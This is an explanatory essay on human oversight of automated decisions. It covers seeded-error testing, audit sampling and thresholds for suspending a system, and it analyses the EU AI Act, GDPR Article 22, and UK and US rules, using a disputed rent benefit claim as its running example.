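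Reviewers may also put their employer's interests first without being told to. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with AI recommendations and some without. Those who saw recommendations were no more likely to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that was not, and employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people who benefit from an approval should not give it, and that organisations should drop output targets for reviewers.

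Reviewers also need to be able to reach someone with authority over the whole system. The benefits official can pay one claimant whom the system would refuse, but if he discovers that it applies an old income limit to everyone, he needs somebody else to stop it. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. An office should name a person and a deputy who can suspend the system, and let any reviewer call them.

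A reviewer who lacks time or authority may still take the blame for a mistake. The EDPS compares this with accidents that investigators attribute to "pilot error" when training, equipment and procedures also contributed. If an official who handles 400 claims a day misses a letter, an inquiry should examine his workload before his concentration.

### Planting known mistakes

A seeded error is a known mistake that an office places among real cases to measure a reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 36% to 81%. If the reviewer catches 60 of 100, the interval narrows to about 50–70%. With 20 seeded errors, an office can identify a reviewer who catches almost nothing, but it can't tell whether someone who caught 15 is better than someone who caught 12.

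Planting one error a day for four weeks would be less conspicuous than planting 20 among 60 claims in one day, which would make the official suspicious. The office should use altered copies of closed claims, so that no real claimant gets the wrong decision, and include several kinds of mistake, such as a false figure, an omitted letter and an outdated limit. It should also include closed claims on which the recommendation was right, to measure the false override rate as well as the catch rate, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch 100% of the seeded errors.

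Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberately seeding errors into the output of AI agents and giving reviewers a break, a different task or retraining when they miss some, but they have not tested whether this improves decisions. Airports already do something similar with software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. This shows that seeding is practical where each item has a clear right answer, but it is weaker evidence about benefit claims, where the mistake may be a letter missing from the file.

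They also warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes, and that people adapt to any measure that affects them. For example, officials who expect one seeded error a day may stop looking once they find it.

### Checking a random sample

Seeded errors measure only how well reviewers catch the mistakes the office thought to plant. To learn how many mistakes remain after review, someone has to re-examine a random sample of finished decisions. If 5% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. If 1% are wrong, the chance is only 45%. Finding no errors among 60 therefore suggests that the true rate is below about 5%, but not that it is close to zero.

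These figures assume that the checker recognises every error, which requires evidence from outside the wage database.

The statistics of sampling are well established, but sampling has limits as a safeguard. The EDPS points out that sampling finds mistakes after they have taken effect, does not help people outside the sample, and can miss faults that affect one group. Suppose delivery drivers make 10% of all claims and the office decides 20% of theirs wrongly. A random sample of 60 claims has about a 30% chance of including none of those mistakes. The office could sample drivers' claims separately if it suspects a problem with how they are decided.

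### Watching overrides and outcomes

Overrides are simple to count with software, but the count is easy to misread. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This could mean that the officers deferred to it, or that it was usually right.

A steady override rate isn't reassuring either. When the system is right on 95% of 2,000 claims, the official who catches half of its mistakes and overrides 5% of its correct recommendations will override 145. If its accuracy falls to 70%, he will override 370, and the jump should alert the office. But if its accuracy falls because of a bad source that he also relies on, and he catches only 10% of its mistakes, he will override 130. The office would see slightly fewer overrides than before, while wrong final decisions would rise from 145 to 610.

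Review times can help test whether oversight is working. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or that don't take longer when cases get harder. Cigna had figures of this kind on its scorecards, and an organisation that wanted to test its oversight would have treated a review time of 1.2 seconds as a warning sign.

Outcomes are better evidence of whether decisions were right, provided the office that made the decisions learns of them. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal against a PXDX denial. If wrongly refused patients appealed at that rate, even a perfect appeals process would have corrected only about one wrong denial in 20. Totals across many cases can reveal what individual reviewers miss, as they did in the London trial of mammogram AI. For this reason, Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers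 are better placed than individual physicians to watch for a decline.

### When to switch the system off

An office could decide in advance how many errors would lead it to suspend the system, because if it waits until errors appear, it will be under pressure to excuse them. For example, it might fully check 60 random decisions each week, which would take one official a day at six minutes each. If 5% of decisions are normally wrong, it would expect to find three errors a week. If it suspends the system whenever it finds eight or more in a week, it will do so needlessly about one week in 100. If the true error rate rises to 15%, it has about a 70% chance of suspending the system in the first week and 91% by the end of the second. With a lower threshold, the office would react faster but have more false alarms. This rule is only an illustration, and an office would have to test it against its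 own past errors.

Switching the system off can create a backlog. If an official needs 18 minutes to decide a claim without it, he can decide 20 a day, and the other 380 will wait. A manager who expects that backlog may ignore the threshold for switching it off. The office therefore needs smaller steps, such as suspending the system only for drivers, suspending recommended refusals while payments continue, or returning to an earlier version of the software. It also needs a rule about which claims come first, and there is a good case for putting tenants facing eviction first.

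A plan like this needs rehearsal, because staff who have not read a full file for two years may take much longer than 18 minutes. Once a month, the office could have officials decide a batch of closed claims without the system, using claims whose right answers are now known. Mistakes would not affect any claimant. The exercise would give the office a current baseline for how fast and how accurately its staff work unaided, and give the officials some practice. Neither Mitchell and colleagues nor the World Economic Forum article specifies how much practice is enough to keep a skill, so the office would have to check whether the monthly scores decline.

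## What does the law require of human oversight?

Whether reviewers get the time, skill and authority they need depends partly on what the law requires organisations to provide. The EU's AI Act sets out in detail what a reviewer must be able to do. Data protection law instead restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, so courts and regulators have to decide how much a person must contribute. Most of these rules concern the AI system, and few would have helped the rent claimant, whose trouble began with a false figure in a government database.

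### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help public authorities decide who qualifies for benefits. The Act calls the organisation that develops a system its provider and the one that uses it its deployer. The rent claimant's office is British, so the Act does not bind it, but a similar office in an EU country would be a deployer.

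The European Commission's official online text, *Article 14*, sets out the rules on human oversight in five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. It is easy to foresee that an official might approve recommendations without reading them. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

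Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable reviewers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Clause | What the reviewer must be able to do | What this could mean for the rent claim |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions | Know that it takes March income from the wage database without comparing it with payslips |
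| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the clause calls automation bias | Remember that a tidy half page invites agreement |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that "income £1,840" is one database entry and that nobody has verified it |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Pay the claim despite the recommended refusal |
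| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt it on finding that it applies an old income limit |

The article lists abilities but does not oblige the reviewer to use them. An official could have all five and still refuse the claim after reading half a page. Clause (a) concerns how the system operates. A system that correctly compares a false wage with the right limit is not malfunctioning, so the official could monitor it perfectly and see nothing wrong.

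Paragraph 5 covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Before a deployer acts on an identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The paragraph does not require the two people to use different evidence, so if both rely on the same blurred image, they may well make the same mistake.

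### What deployers must do, and from when

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as support. The list does not include time, though a regulator could treat sufficient time as part of support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and tell people that they are subject to it.

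They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months could be too short for an appeal. In the Cigna case, an outside reviewer first read the patient's medical record seven months after the blood test.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the same dates as of 20 November and describes them as fixed, regardless of when the technical standards appear. A system already in use when its date arrives falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly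 afterwards. Systems for public authorities must eventually comply even without such a change, and the original Act gave them until 2 August 2030.

An organisation cannot avoid the high-risk rules just by having a person make the final decision, according to reports by the law firms Arthur Cox and Hogan Lovells on the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) says that in employment the main consideration is how much the system actually influences the decision. The guidelines were still a draft in mid-November. Providers assess for themselves whether one of the Act's exemptions applies.

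### Which data the Act covers

Three provisions deal with faulty data. They are in Article 26, the European Commission's *Article 10* and the European Commission's *Article 15*.

| Provision | What it covers | What it requires | Would it address the false wage figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Data for training, validating and testing the system | Relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors | No, because a claimant's file is none of these |
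| Article 15 | Errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment | As much resilience as possible | Perhaps, if the system could have noticed that a payslip contradicted the database |
| Article 26(4) | Input data that the deployer controls | Relevant and sufficiently representative | Probably not, because the figure was relevant but wrong, and the office may not control the database |

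The Act is therefore stricter about the data used to build the system than about the data it receives in use. Article 10 requires training data to reflect the setting where the system will operate, so it would help with the delivery drivers if they were already claiming when the provider chose that data. If the depot opens later, the office has to rely on Article 15, which requires consistent accuracy throughout the system's life, and on its own duty to monitor.

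The Act's labelling rules, which have applied since August 2026, concern outside sources more directly. Organisations must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. But Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) points out that a label describes how content was made, not whether it is true, and that fraudsters are the least likely to add one. According to Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content*, text needs no label if someone has reviewed it and a named person takes responsibility for it. An analyst who reads an unlabelled article may be relying on a reviewer she knows nothing about.

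### Can anyone enforce a duty to be aware of bias?

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the AI Act mentions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, say they know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. The European Parliament, citing experiments, had earlier called for training and safer design to overcome automation bias. The final text requires only that reviewers can "remain aware" of it.

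Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot meet Article 14's duty on automation bias just by printing a warning in the manual. The article requires oversight to be effective, and a provider that never checks whether its warning works cannot know whether it meets that requirement. They also note that Article 14 puts the duty on the provider, although the deployer controls workload, training and other likely causes of the bias. They argue that deployers share the duty through Article 26. This is plausible, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias and no court has ruled on the question.

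Proving a breach would be difficult. One wrong decision rarely shows bias, since a careful official might have made the same mistake, and recreating the work in an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the reviewers' working conditions, including the time stamps on their decisions. Cigna's 1.2 seconds would be persuasive evidence. But an official who spent two minutes on each half-page summary could look diligent in the logs without opening a file.

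Experts also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaches the threshold, but the employer may still judge the process fair. The employer has a good argument, because seven interviews cannot be divided equally and the most even split, four to three, always breaches the threshold.

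A provider that fears a fine may also make reviewers too distrustful of the system, for instance by adding doubts to every output. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the deployer and the people it decides about would suffer the consequences of wrong overrides. Such prompts can lower accuracy, as the instruction to be more suspicious did in the earlier example.

They propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases. They say it would be best to test each oversight arrangement, but they doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that officials received a warning, but even explicit training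 only partly helped Skitka's students. Only a test of reviewers' performance, such as one with deliberately planted errors, would show whether the warning had worked.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that includes safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

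An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve every output. Guidelines from EU data protection authorities (2018) rule out such token gestures by requiring a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The rent official had the authority to change the decision but considered only half a page.

In the SCHUFA case in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further and ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her, it gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but kept the weighting secret and argued that its customers made the decisions. But the German court that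 referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time.

The court wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If the bank alone had counted as the decision-maker, the rules on automated decisions would not have required SCHUFA to explain the score to the woman. She could have asked the bank, but it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can still count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even if the provider and deployer have met all their oversight duties under the AI Act. The EDPS similarly advises deployers to presume that a decision is automated wherever reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

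The SCHUFA ruling does not specify how much reliance is too much. An official who follows 93% of the recommendations from a system that is right 95% of the time may have thought carefully about every claim or about none, so a regulator would need to know what the official read as well as how often he agreed.

The GDPR also has rules on accuracy, which apply whether or not anyone uses AI. Organisations must take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate and up to date, and people can demand that they correct errors. A person who disputes a figure can usually require the organisation to restrict its use of the figure while it checks. Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU, so they apply to the false wage figure in the rent claim, and they address it much more directly than any rule on human oversight does. But they help only if somebody notices the error and the organisation reads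 the complaint. The claimant did complain, but the summary left out her letter. The rules also cover only personal data, so they would not apply to an invented court case or football match.

### The British and American tests

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

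This test is more explicit than the EU's, but failing it has milder consequences. British organisations may generally automate significant decisions if they inform the person, let her respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health records. If the rent official's involvement was not meaningful, automating the refusal would not necessarily have been unlawful, but the office would owe the claimant these safeguards.

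The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court allowed sentencing judges to consider a secret algorithm's score for the risk of reoffending, as long as the score did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings about its limits. In a 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told federal agencies to provide human oversight, operator training and a route of appeal when AI output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects.

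California has a more precise test for businesses. Under regulations its privacy agency completed in 2025, human involvement means that a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. As under the EU guidelines, reading only the output is not enough. California also adopted a law in September 2026 on firing decisions made only by AI. How much any such rule protects workers depends on how much a manager must do before the decision no longer counts as made only by AI.

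The American rule that best fits the rent claim comes from the much older Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which covers federal benefit programmes that compare records by computer. Before an agency refuses or cuts a payment because of a match, it must normally verify the information independently, including the amount of income and the period in which the person received it. It must also tell the person what it found and give them time to contest it. Independent verification would require a source other than the wage database, such as the employer.

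### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues against relying on these policies.

1. The policies depend on people to notice an algorithm's mistakes and biases and to correct them.
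2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
3. The policies therefore do not protect the public from faulty algorithms.
4. They do make such algorithms easier to adopt, because an agency can answer objections by pointing to the person in charge.
5. When an algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

Green's second premise is too strong if it means that people can never oversee an AI successfully. The endoscopists in Campagner's analysis and the quiz teams did better than their AI, but they had evidence or knowledge of their own, and an office cannot assume that its officials do. Green needs only the weaker claim that a law should not take successful oversight for granted, and the experiments on catch rates support this claim.

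The fourth premise is about politics and is harder to test. *Loomis* is consistent with it, since the court accepted a secret algorithm partly because a judge would make the final decision. Showing that oversight policies generally have this effect would require finding out which systems agencies would have abandoned without those policies.

The fifth premise draws on *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a person with limited control over an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

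A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how this can happen. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge Uber. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, so she was not merely a scapegoat. But they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency.

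The person operating or reviewing an automated system does not always take the blame when it fails. In 2023, the royal commission on Australia's Robodebt scheme directed its harshest criticism at ministers and senior officials. The AI Act also places its oversight duties on providers and deployers, not on individual reviewers, which should make it harder for a company to blame its staff. The company could still try to defend itself by showing that it had assigned a trained person with a stop button.

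Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. The AI Act stops short of this. It requires public authorities to describe their oversight measures before they use most high-risk systems, but a description doesn't show whether reviewers catch mistakes. Green's proposal would also have to require evidence that oversight works when the source records are wrong, because a trial on claims with accurate wage records would be weak evidence of that.

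### Reasons to keep a person anyway

An office might keep a human decision-maker even if doing so did not improve accuracy. In the earlier example of a good system, human review raised the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 145 out of 2,000 claims, so the other benefits of having a reviewer would have to justify 45 more mistakes.

One benefit is a real appeal, in which the claimant can present new evidence to someone with the power to change the result. This justifies having a person hear appeals, but not having one approve every recommendation. The person hearing the appeal should also be independent of the first decision and willing to read the file. In the Cigna case, another of the company's doctors heard a first appeal and did not correct the mistake.

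People also want reasons from someone they can question. The AI Act gives people affected by many high-risk decisions a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Software can print reasons too, but an official can respond when a claimant asks why he believed the database over her payslip. An official who can say only that the system recommended refusal explains no more than the software does.

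Responsibility is a more awkward reason to keep a human reviewer. A person can explain a decision to a court, apologise or resign, and the public may think that only a person should take away someone's home or liberty. But the more an organisation relies on this reason, the more it risks creating a "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for a system's failures despite having little control over them. Holding an official responsible is fair only if they had the time and information to decide differently, and the manager who set their workload should answer for that workload.

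Finally, a person can use discretion when a rule produces a result that nobody intended. Suppose a tenant's income exceeds the limit in one month only because her employer paid wages it had owed her since the winter. English law has long protected this flexibility. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the House of Lords held that a public body with discretion may follow a policy but must remain willing to listen to someone with something new to say. Discretion also allows prejudice, and two officials may treat the same tenant differently, which is one reason offices buy automated systems. An office could limit these risks by letting officials depart from the rule only in the tenant's favour and requiring them to record why. The official would still have to read enough of the tenant's file to learn about the late wages.
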